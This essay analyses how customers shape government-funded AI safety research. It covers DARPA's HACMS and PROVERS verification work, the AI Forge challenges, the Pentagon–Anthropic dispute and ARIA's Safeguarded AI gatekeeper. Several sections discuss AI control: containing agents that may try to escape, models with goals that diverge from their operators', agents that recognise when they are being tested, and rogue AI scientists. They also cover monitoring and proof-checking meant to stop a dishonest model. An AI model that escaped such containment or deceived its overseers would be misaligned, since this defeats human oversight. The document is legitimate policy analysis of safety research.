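DARPA is continuing this work through its current programme, PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary engineers write and maintain proofs as part of their normal work. In September 2025 the aerospace company Collins, which leads one of the PROVERS teams, reported that its software for groups of surveillance drones had run unchanged on seL4. The test was a simulation that used a real computer but no aircraft. seL4's support for multi-core processors was still unfinished, so parts of the software had to run elsewhere (Cofer, 2025, *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*).

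DARPA is also helping to pay for adoption, which it normally leaves to the services. Under the *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, DARPA and each service jointly fund projects of about two years on equipment already in use. The projects measure how much the tools improve security and how much money, time and expertise they require. DARPA plans to turn the results into a guide for other programmes. It is also exploring smaller, 18-month projects that would pay toolmakers to work with defence contractors.

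In June 2025 the Air Force became the first service to choose a system for this, the MQ-9 Reaper drone. It chose the Reaper partly because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than for other candidates, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Starting with an easier case is sensible, but success there will be weaker evidence about harder ones. The choice came eight years after HACMS ended and nine months after NIO's car went into production.

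Darren Cofer, who worked on both HACMS and PROVERS, wrote in a July 2026 abstract for the workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering* that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adopting formal methods, even though big technology companies already use them at scale. Technology companies may find adoption easier partly because they often settle for weaker guarantees. Facebook's checking tool proves only that code is free of two kinds of error, but it checks a change in less than ten minutes, so programmers can use it every day.

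In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the conference organisers describe a deadlock in which nobody invests in making the technology easier to use without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require something immature. Regulators may be starting to break this deadlock. A draft European standard for operating systems now includes formal verification among its measures against security risks. Before this change, the maker of a verified system would have received no credit for its proofs and would still have had to produce weaker evidence. A rule like this could give companies a reason to pay for a technology that they already had reason to trust after a successful demonstration.

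### Why alignment is harder to specify

AI is now removing much of the labour of writing proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, as Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). If this labour were the only obstacle, verification could soon spread much faster than it did after HACMS, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

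Specifying what a program should do was already difficult for ordinary software. Verifying the CompCert compiler took about three person-years, far fewer than the seL4 microkernel, and Fisher and colleagues think one reason is that a compiler's job is easier to describe. The program it produces should do the same thing as the program it was given. A correct microkernel has no similarly short description. In 2025 Mike Dodds of Galois, which wrote much of the quadcopter's software, titled an essay on the problem *Specifications Don't Exist*.

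Specifications are much harder to write for alignment. Nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means to manipulate a user, or to give advice that is literally true but misleading. Even if a computer verified a proof that a system met a flawed definition of manipulation, the system could still manipulate people in ways the definition missed.

HACMS researchers also had an advantage that alignment researchers lack. They wrote much of their software to be easy to verify, and Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code. A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code a developer writes line by line, and there is no obvious way to rewrite it in a safer programming language.

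The partitions carry over better to AI. Engineers could treat an AI model like the helicopter's camera software and prove that it cannot reach the network or switch off its own monitoring. This would be valuable, especially against a model trying to escape control. But a chatbot has to send its answers to people, and a harmful answer would go through a channel the designers deliberately left open.

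HACMS could avoid most of these difficulties because its military user had a simple idea of correct behaviour, which was to obey only authorised commands. People running an alignment programme will be tempted to adopt the same idea if they want equally clear results. They could end up working mainly on operator control, even if no customer asks them to, because it is the easiest part of alignment to specify.

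## AI Forge: alignment problems chosen with national-security users

AI Forge is an American programme of university research on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is an AI system's ability to keep working properly under attack. DARPA announced it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of the country's academic science. Alignment researchers study many of the same problems, but AI Forge aims to solve them for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and officials from those agencies helped choose the questions.

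The programme is too new to have results. So far it has only a set of research questions and some rules for applicants. These are still useful evidence, because a customer can influence research by shaping the questions, before there are any results.

### From the AI Action Plan to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began as a one-sentence recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The sentence called for a technology programme on the same three subjects, led by DARPA with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and did not mention military users. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, lists the recommendation among the plan's measures on innovation rather than security, and describes control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". A civilian agency could have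 built a programme on that description, but the White House made a military one much more likely by putting DARPA in charge.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), might have been a civilian counterweight. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it, removed "safety" from its name and made it the main government contact for AI companies on testing and research. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and President Trump was campaigning to rename AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) links the campaign to a presidential action of September 2026, and *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's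 toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treats the label as an attempt to improve the technology's image.

Despite the centre's latest change of name, the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match the ones Lutnick set in 2025. They include testing AI models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and protecting American companies from foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. None clearly requires the centre to represent people harmed by an AI system that is obeying its operator.

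DARPA settled most of AI Forge's content at a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials agreed on the most important problems. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it. In June it published fifteen challenges in *AI Forge*, the report that university teams have to follow when they propose research.

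DARPA lists no university researchers among the workshop's participants, although universities will lead all the projects. Nobody there represented the people whom military AI might affect, unless some of the other officials did. DARPA managers normally have an idea first and then look for a military service that might want it, but here more than fifteen possible users helped choose the topics.

### Who chooses the projects and who can apply

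Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, runs the competition for AI Forge's projects, which DARPA calls Project Ventures. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university submits a five-page abstract on one of the challenges. A Governing Council invites some applicants to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Each winning team has twelve months to do its research and demonstrates the results to the council.

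GovSignals, the company behind the programme's online platform, lists thirteen government sponsors, though not the members of the council. Eleven work in defence or intelligence, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Pentagon's central AI office, and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA. The other two, NSF and CAISI, are civilian. The list does not show how much influence each sponsor has. NSF presumably has more than most because it developed the programme with DARPA, but it described AI Forge's purpose in almost the same words as DARPA, so there is no public sign that it wanted a different programme.

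The AI companies are supposed to contribute models, computing power and expertise in return for some influence. DARPA tells them that taking part can "expand national security credibility" and help them shape the tools for verifying future AI systems. It also told universities that it would show their submissions to the companies' national-security representatives once the companies joined. The companies are therefore a second group of customers, and they may want the research partly because it would help them sell to national-security users.

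In an early request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities about their partnerships with defence contractors, whether they could support classified research, and what "Transition Track Record" those partnerships had produced. It received nearly 130 responses. An excellent alignment group with no defence contacts would have had little to write under these headings. However, the request was a survey of interest, not the competition itself, and universities can join the forum without ever having held a federal contract.

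Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part, and independent non-profit groups, which do a good deal of alignment research, can join only as a university's partner. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can work on a project if the government approves them. Each university may submit only one abstract to DARPA per cycle, so its interpretability researchers may have to compete with its security researchers for the slot.

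DARPA originally expected to spend between $750,000 and $3 million or more on each project. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, which covered salaries and overheads but not computing. That is a reasonable amount for one team for one year, although a typical DARPA programme is much longer and better funded.

The one-year term will affect what people propose. A year is enough to make a promising method work on a realistic task, but it is short for developing a new theory, or for a team whose first approach turns out to be wrong. AI research moves so fast that a three-year project could end up studying models that nobody uses any more. This may explain the short term better than military pressure, which shortened DARPA's programmes in the 1990s. DARPA cites the pace of AI research as its reason for revising the challenges every six months, and teams can apply again in later cycles.

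### What the list includes and leaves out

Most of the fifteen challenges would look normal in a civilian alignment programme. They include working out why a model made a decision, tracing a failure that only appears after many steps, and containing AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools). None of the challenges is one that only a military could want, such as targeting or battlefield planning, which suggests that the military's influence on selection was not overwhelming.

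The influence is easier to see in what the list omits. It has no challenge on chatbots that flatter their users or encourage dependence, or on systems that serve their operator at other people's expense. DARPA mentions manipulation repeatedly in the report, but always as something an adversary does to an AI system, never as something an AI system does to its users. This makes sense for a security agency, whose officers worry mainly about attackers.

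A national-security programme can reasonably concentrate on national security, and the topics it leaves out may get money elsewhere. The omissions matter more if AI Forge is the main public funder of this kind of research in the United States, because university groups will then tend to move towards the questions it pays for. DARPA hopes for something like this, writing that the programme's focus on security and reliability should help steer the wider AI community towards capabilities that national security needs.

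One challenge also shows how hard it can be to separate alignment from capability research. The task is to find ways to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries beyond human expertise. Alignment researchers care a lot about this problem of supervising systems that know more than people do, which they call scalable oversight. But DARPA presents the challenge as a way to advance AI systems that carry out research, including research on AI. A team could meet it with a better way to catch a system's mistakes, and a company could then use that method to train a more capable system. In DARPA's June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. He may have meant "capabilities" loosely, but people wouldn't normally describe a safety programme that way.

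### How DARPA words the problems

The differences from civilian alignment research are clearer in the wording of individual challenges. The table compares five challenges with how alignment researchers usually approach the same subjects.

| Subject | DARPA's question | A typical alignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model | How can a model recognise its own uncertainty and defer to people when its goals or circumstances change? | How can a model keep the goals people intended in situations that its training did not cover? |
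| Containing agents | How can we contain an agent without making it less effective on its mission? | How can we contain an agent that is trying to escape, and how much performance is that worth? |
| Correcting agents at work | How can we put an agent back on course immediately without degrading the mission? | When should an agent stop, and will it let people stop it? |
| Systems that keep learning | How can we protect them from attackers who feed them bad data? | Should we use them at all, if earlier safety tests may no longer apply? |
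| Science beyond human expertise | How can we check that the results are correct and reproducible? | How can we supervise a system that may be able to mislead us? |

DARPA's second and third questions contain nearly the same condition. Researchers have to correct an agent "without degrading mission performance" and contain it without degrading mission effectiveness. Taken literally, this rules out any safety measure that makes the agent less effective at its mission. Suppose the only reliable way to control an agent is to make it wait for a person's approval before each important action. This would slow the agent down, so a team that followed the wording strictly would reject the idea, even if it made the agent much safer.

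DARPA itself does not apply the condition so strictly. In explaining the containment challenge, it accepts trade-offs and suggests that only high-stakes actions might need advance approval. In the steering challenge, it wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Both passages are hard to reconcile with a ban on slowing the mission down, which suggests that the ban is an ambition rather than a rule. The condition is still an example of customers influencing the specification, but an alignment programme with commercial customers would probably have a version of it.

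DARPA defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". Alignment researchers often use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures that prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to cause it. DARPA's definition is closer to alignment in general. However, the challenges usually replace the human with an "operator". Researchers have to show that a model follows the operator's intent and correct any agent that departs from it.

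This is operator control, which was also the aim of HACMS. The military is only partly responsible for the choice, because many civilian researchers also work on obedience without asking whom the system should obey.

Having a military customer changes how much this omission matters. Most of what a company wants from a chatbot is harmless to outsiders, even if its interests sometimes conflict with theirs. An army may use an AI system to hurt people deliberately and lawfully. A system that obeys more reliably could help the army avoid hitting the wrong target, and would also make it better at hitting the targets it chooses. Whether that is good for the public depends on the army's decisions, which AI Forge does not study.

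The challenge on continual learning is the clearest case of a customer's requirement becoming a fixed assumption. In continual learning, an AI system keeps learning from new data while in use, whereas most current models change only when their developer updates them. DARPA says that retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield, and the challenge "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". The task for researchers is then to make such systems secure against an enemy who feeds them misleading data.

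An alignment researcher might well have started by asking whether the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. A system that has kept learning for six months may behave differently from the one that passed the safety tests, even if no enemy has interfered. DARPA recognises that continual learning creates serious security problems, but it didn't ask teams whether the military should use it. A good defence of the challenge is that the military may deploy such systems anyway and would be better off with secure ones. This defence assumes that the research won't affect the decision to deploy. If the main objection to continual learning is that it is insecure, research that makes it more secure also makes deployment more likely.

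### Who judges success

Customers' influence on evaluation is harder to assess because no project has finished, but the programme gives sponsors plenty of opportunity to exert it. The Governing Council chooses the teams and later watches their demonstrations. DARPA also wants researchers to measure interpretability methods on "mission-relevant benchmarks", and hopes the robustness tests will be good enough for officials who certify systems for use.

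DARPA's ideas about testing are mostly good. It says that existing benchmarks do not predict how AI agents behave in practice and that some agents can recognise when they are being tested. It asks for tests that change over time, check for deception and drifting goals, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes rather than average performance. A civilian regulator would want all of this. The earlier worry about an exam that rewards only speed does not apply to the June report, at least as written.

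The regulator might still choose different scenarios. For example, an agent defending a military network might, as a side effect, cut off a civilian hospital that shares some of the network's equipment. A test of mission assurance could count this as a success because the operator's network kept running, while a test designed for the public would count it as a failure. Both tests could use the same software and statistical methods, so an outsider would need to see the scenarios to know which kind of safety the programme had measured.

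DARPA also judges the programme partly by adoption. Its stated hypothesis is that research on these subjects can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. This follows from the agency's interest in getting research into use, and it gives researchers a better chance of having an effect. But a finding that some AI system is too dangerous to use would slow adoption, and it is not obvious how DARPA would count such a finding.

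### Evidence that this is still alignment research

In the June report, DARPA makes some of the central concerns of alignment research part of a national research agenda. Alignment researchers had spent years trying to persuade governments to consider problems like these. DARPA discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. It tells containment researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. It is also concerned that a "rogue" AI scientist might cause physical or digital harm.

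Solving these problems would also help people outside the military. A rogue AI scientist would be dangerous to everyone, and methods for containing one in a defence laboratory should be useful in a hospital or a university, as should methods for finding out why an agent failed. DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records of what an AI system did. Courts and legislators could use these records to hold the military to account, if they had access.

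DARPA also argues that private industry leaves these challenges "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer no immediate commercial return. If so, a military customer is paying for work that would not otherwise happen, and some bias in the choice of questions might be acceptable.

DARPA's claim that these challenges are underfunded is more plausible for some than for others. Few companies need an agent that can work with several levels of classified information without mixing them up, but companies that sell AI agents already have commercial reasons to contain them and protect them from attack. The *Whose Safety?* survey showed that academics do not neglect interpretability. It also found few papers on deployed systems, which supports DARPA's complaint that too little research deals with realistic use. DARPA provides no spending figures of its own, so the claim is hard to check as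 a whole.

The programme's licensing rules are better evidence of public benefit. GovSignals tells applicants to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software. DARPA told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond, but its terms were slightly weaker than GovSignals's. It described sharing results among the forum's members, and only "preferably" as open source. If the teams publish their software, a hospital or a foreign company can adopt it without asking the Pentagon, as the carmaker NIO did with seL4.

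Open licences limit a customer's control over who uses a result, but they do much less to limit the customer's influence on what researchers produce. For example, a containment tool might be free to everyone but useful to almost nobody outside the military because it works only with the military's networks.

Some people in the alignment community welcome the military connection. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on *LessWrong*, a forum where many alignment researchers write, reproduces a letter from AI Forge's manager, Matthew Marge. The people who posted it added that bringing government, academia and industry together is a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

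They did not develop the argument much, but there is a strong case for it. The armed forces will use AI whether or not alignment researchers help them, and an AI system that misinterprets an order could do more damage in a military command centre than in an office. Researchers who refuse to work with the military may keep their independence but have no effect on some of the most dangerous uses. The programme also gives university teams access to advanced models and substantial computing power that many could not otherwise afford.

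The main weakness of this case is the assumption that the amount of military AI is fixed. If commanders limit their use of AI agents because they do not trust them, research that makes the agents more trustworthy will lead to wider use. That could still be an improvement if the agents are safe enough. People who expect rapid military adoption in any case should find the *LessWrong* argument convincing. But people who think unreliability is one of the few things slowing adoption have reason to hesitate, and AI Forge's own hypothesis about faster adoption gives their view some support.

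### The second cycle

DARPA revised the challenges later in 2026. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from fifteen, and a new fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence people need before they trust a system.

| Subject | First cycle, June 2026 | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behaviour; failures over many steps; automated explanations; AI agents; evaluating scientific discovery | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
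| Control | Steerability; tracing components and updates; containment; correction during use; predictive evaluation | Enforcing authorised limits; checking steerability as objectives and conditions change; controlling autonomous research and experiments |
| Robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Protecting the mission from adaptive adversaries; keeping AI secure and available after an attack |
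| Assurance | Not a separate subject | Verifying science that exceeds human expertise; keeping up the case for trusting a system on a mission |

The language is somewhat more military than before. The main question about control is now whether people can keep "effective authority" over agents as mission objectives change. The main questions for three of the four subjects (all but interpretability) refer to a mission. This is weak evidence that customers are shaping the research more, since the June report already referred to missions often and somebody may have edited the new titles just to sound more consistent.

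The changes in substance are mixed. Continual learning no longer has its own challenge, although it and the protection of training data could come back under the broader headings. Controlling autonomous research, which in June was one example in the discussion of containment, is now a separate challenge. This brings the second cycle closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, who have long worried about AI systems that do research with little supervision, particularly research on AI. The challenge of verifying scientific results beyond human expertise also remains, even though it has no obvious connection with fighting a war.

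An earlier version of GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described the first cycle as closed. The company's description of the programme listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. When it does, the winning abstracts will be better evidence than the challenges of what research will follow, because a challenge as broad as "verify steerability" could lead to a careful study of hidden goals or to work on making drones more obedient.

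### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI Forge does not address who decides what an obedient AI system may do, a question the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about in early 2026. The military already used Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks, but the company did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

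In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of Claude and gave it until 27 February to agree. Pentagon officials said that they did not intend to use Claude in either prohibited way, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that the law has not caught up with, and that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

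President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said included similar limits. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation before hearing the case. These early rulings were about whether the government could lawfully treat the company this way, and did not decide who should set the limits on military AI.

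The dispute shows that operator control can be ambiguous even when everyone wants an AI system to be obedient. Anthropic had trained Claude and set conditions on its use, while the military gave it instructions. Each could claim that a properly controlled model would respect its decisions. AI Forge's second cycle includes a challenge on enforcing authorised limits, but a good solution could enforce Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons or a general's orders equally well, so it would not settle whose authorisation counts.

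It also shows that research on reliability can affect a political argument. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, and he said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. If AI Forge made these weapons more reliable, that objection would weaken. His objection to mass surveillance would not, because a perfectly reliable surveillance system might be even worse for the people it watches. Funding from a security agency could therefore help remove technical objections while leaving others unresolved.

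The dispute is much weaker evidence of how the Pentagon funds research. It was about the terms on which the military could use a finished product, and nobody had asked Anthropic to change a research project. The AI Forge workshop took place in January, before the demand became an ultimatum, and there is no public evidence that the dispute affected the fifteen challenges. The Pentagon could be uncompromising about the products it buys and still give university researchers a lot of freedom.

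Michael, the chief technology officer who oversees DARPA, was also one of the Pentagon's leading figures in the talks with Anthropic, where he held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military use. A researcher who wanted AI Forge to fund work on AI systems that refuse some of their operator's lawful orders would need support from an agency that reports to him. This is a reason to expect few such projects, but not evidence that he or anyone else has turned one down.

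## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: research without a designated customer

DARPA's managers sometimes resist the military services, but they know who their most likely users are, while ARIA's managers often don't. Britain gave ARIA £1 billion over five years and much of DARPA's freedom, but no government department is expected to buy what ARIA funds. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan to prove mathematically that AI systems would not cause serious harm. By the end of 2026, its main focus was tools for verifying software, with cybersecurity as the first use. There is no public sign that a customer ordered the change, so the programme shows how research can move towards particular users even when nobody can demand it.

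### The argument over who ARIA is for

In February 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the proposed agency, ARIA, "a brand in search of a product" and pressed the government to give it a clearer focus. The government wanted ARIA's leaders to choose its subjects, and the law Parliament passed in 2022 left them free to do so.

This argument was partly about who ARIA's customer should be. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, who gave evidence in the debate, has long argued that American innovation owed a great deal to the government buying new technology as well as funding research. On that view, an agency with DARPA's freedom but no buyer has only half of the model. The obvious British buyer was the Ministry of Defence, which could have brought ARIA real problems and paid to develop some of the answers. But close links with the ministry might have exposed ARIA to the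 kind of pressure that made DARPA's programmes shorter and more cautious in the 1990s.

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) shows that the question was still open three years later. Baroness Neville-Jones told ARIA's leaders that DARPA has "a big master, with a big budget" to bring its inventions into use, and that ARIA has no equivalent. She added that the Ministry of Defence was not known for backing British inventions, which weakens the case for making it ARIA's customer. If the ministry rarely bought the results, it could still influence the research while doing little to get it adopted.

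Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, replied that the agency would rely on the private sector, especially scientists who start companies. Matt Clifford, its chair, said that ARIA's programmes needed to look for customers in global markets and that selling to the government was not at their core. Gur expected some results to interest a government department or a large company, but thought it too early to create specific routes for research that might not work.

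ARIA instead pays outside organisations to help researchers find a route to users later. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists nine of these "Activation Partners", including investors, an engineering firm and a group of Cambridge hospitals and researchers. One partner had trained 86 scientists and engineers, who had founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.5 million. A new company still has to find its own customers, and its investors will have views on which ones to seek. ARIA has also created a Chief Translation Officer post to help get its results into use.

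Potential users can influence an agency's targets without being its customers. Gur told the Lords about a programme that aims to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper and more energy-efficient. Its director chose that figure after talking to AI and cloud computing companies, because an improvement of that size would make them reconsider their supply chains. Although the companies had ordered nothing, their influence made the research more ambitious, since a smaller improvement would not have changed what they did.

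ARIA's leaders also care a lot about whether somebody takes up their results. In September 2025, Clifford told MPs that if nobody else wanted to pick up a programme after three to five years, "then that is a failure", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). DARPA's former director Stefanie Tompkins described a less strict standard to the Lords, saying that developing some technology that nobody ever uses is part of the job. DARPA can perhaps be more relaxed because the military will still be there in ten years. An ARIA programme director with no designated user and a few years to find one has good reason to look for whoever can adopt something soon.

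Gur also told the MPs that he had kept ARIA a little too far from policy and regulation. Its neurotechnology team began with almost no contact with regulators and later came to see them as very important. Safeguarded AI needed somebody with authority even more, because its original plan would work only if other people agreed to restrict how they used AI.

### How the gatekeeper was supposed to work

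David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. ARIA argued in the programme's original thesis that ordinary safety tests cannot show that an advanced AI system is safe. Testers put a limited number of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. This can reveal problems, but a model that gives no unsafe answers may still fail on a question they didn't ask.

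Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome would stay below a fixed limit for every starting condition in a defined range, even if there were infinitely many. The "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools and human checks, would let a system operate only if it came with a proof that it met this limit.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid. Engineers, with help from other AI models, would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they do not know about it. They would then specify what counts as safe. One of ARIA's examples allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system harms anyone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. The engineers would then train a system to run the grid, and a separate AI model would search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A small,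 simple program would check the proof, and the company would switch the system on only if the proof passed.

Nobody would have to trust the AI model that found the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is extremely hard. A dishonest or incompetent model could waste the engineers' time, but it couldn't get a bad proof past a sound checker.

ARIA also considered checking a system's actions while the system was running. In this version, the software allows an action only if it can verify that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over.

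The weak point is the model of the world. A proof about a simulated grid gives little assurance about the real one if the engineers left out a kind of storm that brings down several power lines at once. ARIA planned to have people review the models and to monitor whether events matched them, which would catch some, but not all, of these errors.

This idea of safety was broader than that of HACMS, DARPA's programme on hack-proof vehicles, which treated any authorised command as legitimate. A gatekeeper could refuse a command that was likely to hurt a bystander, as long as the specification covered that harm. ARIA recognised that specification writers might neglect other people whom a system affects. It set aside £3.4 million for economists, lawyers and other social scientists to study how to fit the technology into society, including how it might affect people who would never be the programme's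 customers.

ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft that lacks a safety certificate, but no authority could stop a company from using an AI system that lacked a gatekeeper.

### The adopter that the plan assumed

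ARIA was open about this problem. Its most ambitious hope was for a global scientific consensus that people could still benefit enough from the most advanced AI if they used it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Countries or companies could then agree to restrict its use in this way. Adoption therefore depended on a future international agreement, which ARIA had no power to bring about.

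The thesis supported this hope with a simple game theory model in which two players race to develop powerful AI. Each player chooses either mainstream AI or the safe design, which delays most of the economic benefits for ten years. In the table, a catastrophic accident has a value of 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident has a value of 1.

| A player's expected result | The other player chooses the safe design | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
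|---|---|---|
| The player chooses the safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| The player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. If the other player chooses the safe design, matching yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the other chooses mainstream AI, matching yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. Both matching outcomes are therefore stable. A company that adopted the gatekeeper alone would do very badly, so the plan needed an agreement and could not spread from one customer to the next.

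The favourable result also depends heavily on the assumption that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. ARIA chose this figure because it was the least confident assumption it could make, and did not estimate it from evidence. If the chance is below about a third and the other numbers stay the same, each player does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does, so both have reason to break the agreement. A government would therefore find this argument convincing only if it were very worried about AI and believed its rivals were equally worried.

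The plan also had more ordinary users. ARIA wanted to show by the end of the programme that a verified system could outperform existing methods in at least one practical field, such as running electricity grids, managing supply chains or designing clinical trials. It wanted the application to be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. A grid operator could adopt such a system without waiting for a treaty, and ARIA hoped that a few successes like this would help create the consensus.

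ARIA considered these users from early on. After publishing the first version of the thesis in February 2024, it received feedback that the tools might not suit real applications. It responded by moving the first call for application teams ahead of most of the technical work, so that those teams could find out what customers needed.

### From gatekeeper to cybersecurity

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase first. In June 2025, it had invited bids for £18 million, all for one non-profit organisation, to develop the AI models that the gatekeeper needed. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. The organisation's board would have the single mission of ensuring that decisions about the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to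 raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

This organisation would have been the closest thing the programme had to a customer. It was due to approve the requirements for some of the software tools in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. The tools' developers would have had a user with its own staff, money and opinions, and a duty to the public.

It was never created. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit evaluator, showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. He mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just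 stop it right now?" Gur agreed on a call soon afterwards.

Few public funders could cancel an £18 million competition so quickly, and the decision probably saved money. With no customer for the programme, nobody outside ARIA had to agree, as far as the public record shows. At DARPA, a military service that was counting on the results would have had a chance to object, or at least to ask what would replace them.

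Early in 2026, ARIA dropped the second, larger phase of its work on applications and cancelled the competition for it. Small teams had been studying possible uses, and ARIA had planned to choose two to four fields in July 2026 and to have working products or pilots by the end of 2027. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them, but moved its main effort on applications to cybersecurity.

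ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. ARIA had thought the public might never get open access to powerful models that can do harm as well as good, but now considered this disproved. The original plan would have kept the most powerful models in a secure facility and released only narrow, verified products. That makes much less sense if an attacker can use a similar model without any gatekeeper. If a hacker uses a different AI system to break into a power station, better security helps protect the station, but having a verified AI system run it does not.

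Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she gave two reasons for the programme's new focus on making society more resilient. AI was progressing quickly, which had already led ARIA to move the £18 million into its work on tools, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

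The thesis said much less about the second reason than the first, although the second removed the adopter on which the original plan depended. ARIA still has a weaker version of the old ambition, which it calls "discursive impact". It hopes that working examples will change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is possible. ARIA also expects direct benefits from the components it funds, and wider ones as other people build on its tools. It thinks the most important applications will probably come from others after the programme ends in 2027.

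In the latest step, ARIA published a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. ARIA planned to give three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important security software and prove key facts about it. The teams would work in eight-week cycles. A team would spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "Red Team" would spend a week trying to break it, and the Blue Team would spend the last week studying the results and agreeing on a new target with ARIA.

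### Adaptation or drift

ARIA may have adapted sensibly to a changing world when it stopped paying for work that had become unnecessary or unlikely to succeed. It may instead have drifted, as a programme that loses its intended adopter can, towards whichever users were nearest and easiest to satisfy. The two can look the same from outside, because a drifting agency will usually have respectable reasons for each step.

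The case for adaptation is strongest for the machine-learning phase. If AI companies are about to develop an ability anyway, a public agency has little reason to pay £18 million for it. Later events support Dalrymple's forecast: by October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem were using Claude to verify more than a hundred software libraries. ARIA also put the money into open-source tools for general use, which suggests it wasn't trying to please a particular customer.

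Dropping the larger applications phase is harder to judge. Faster AI progress makes it more urgent to control power grids safely, as well as to protect them from hackers. ARIA's argument about openly available models explains why it wanted stronger defences, but it doesn't show that verified control systems had become less useful. ARIA had a fixed budget and had to choose, and Dalrymple favoured software partly because it gives faster feedback, at a time when the programme needed "to make an impact sooner". That is a reasonable argument, but a programme that followed it would drift towards whatever people can adopt quickly.

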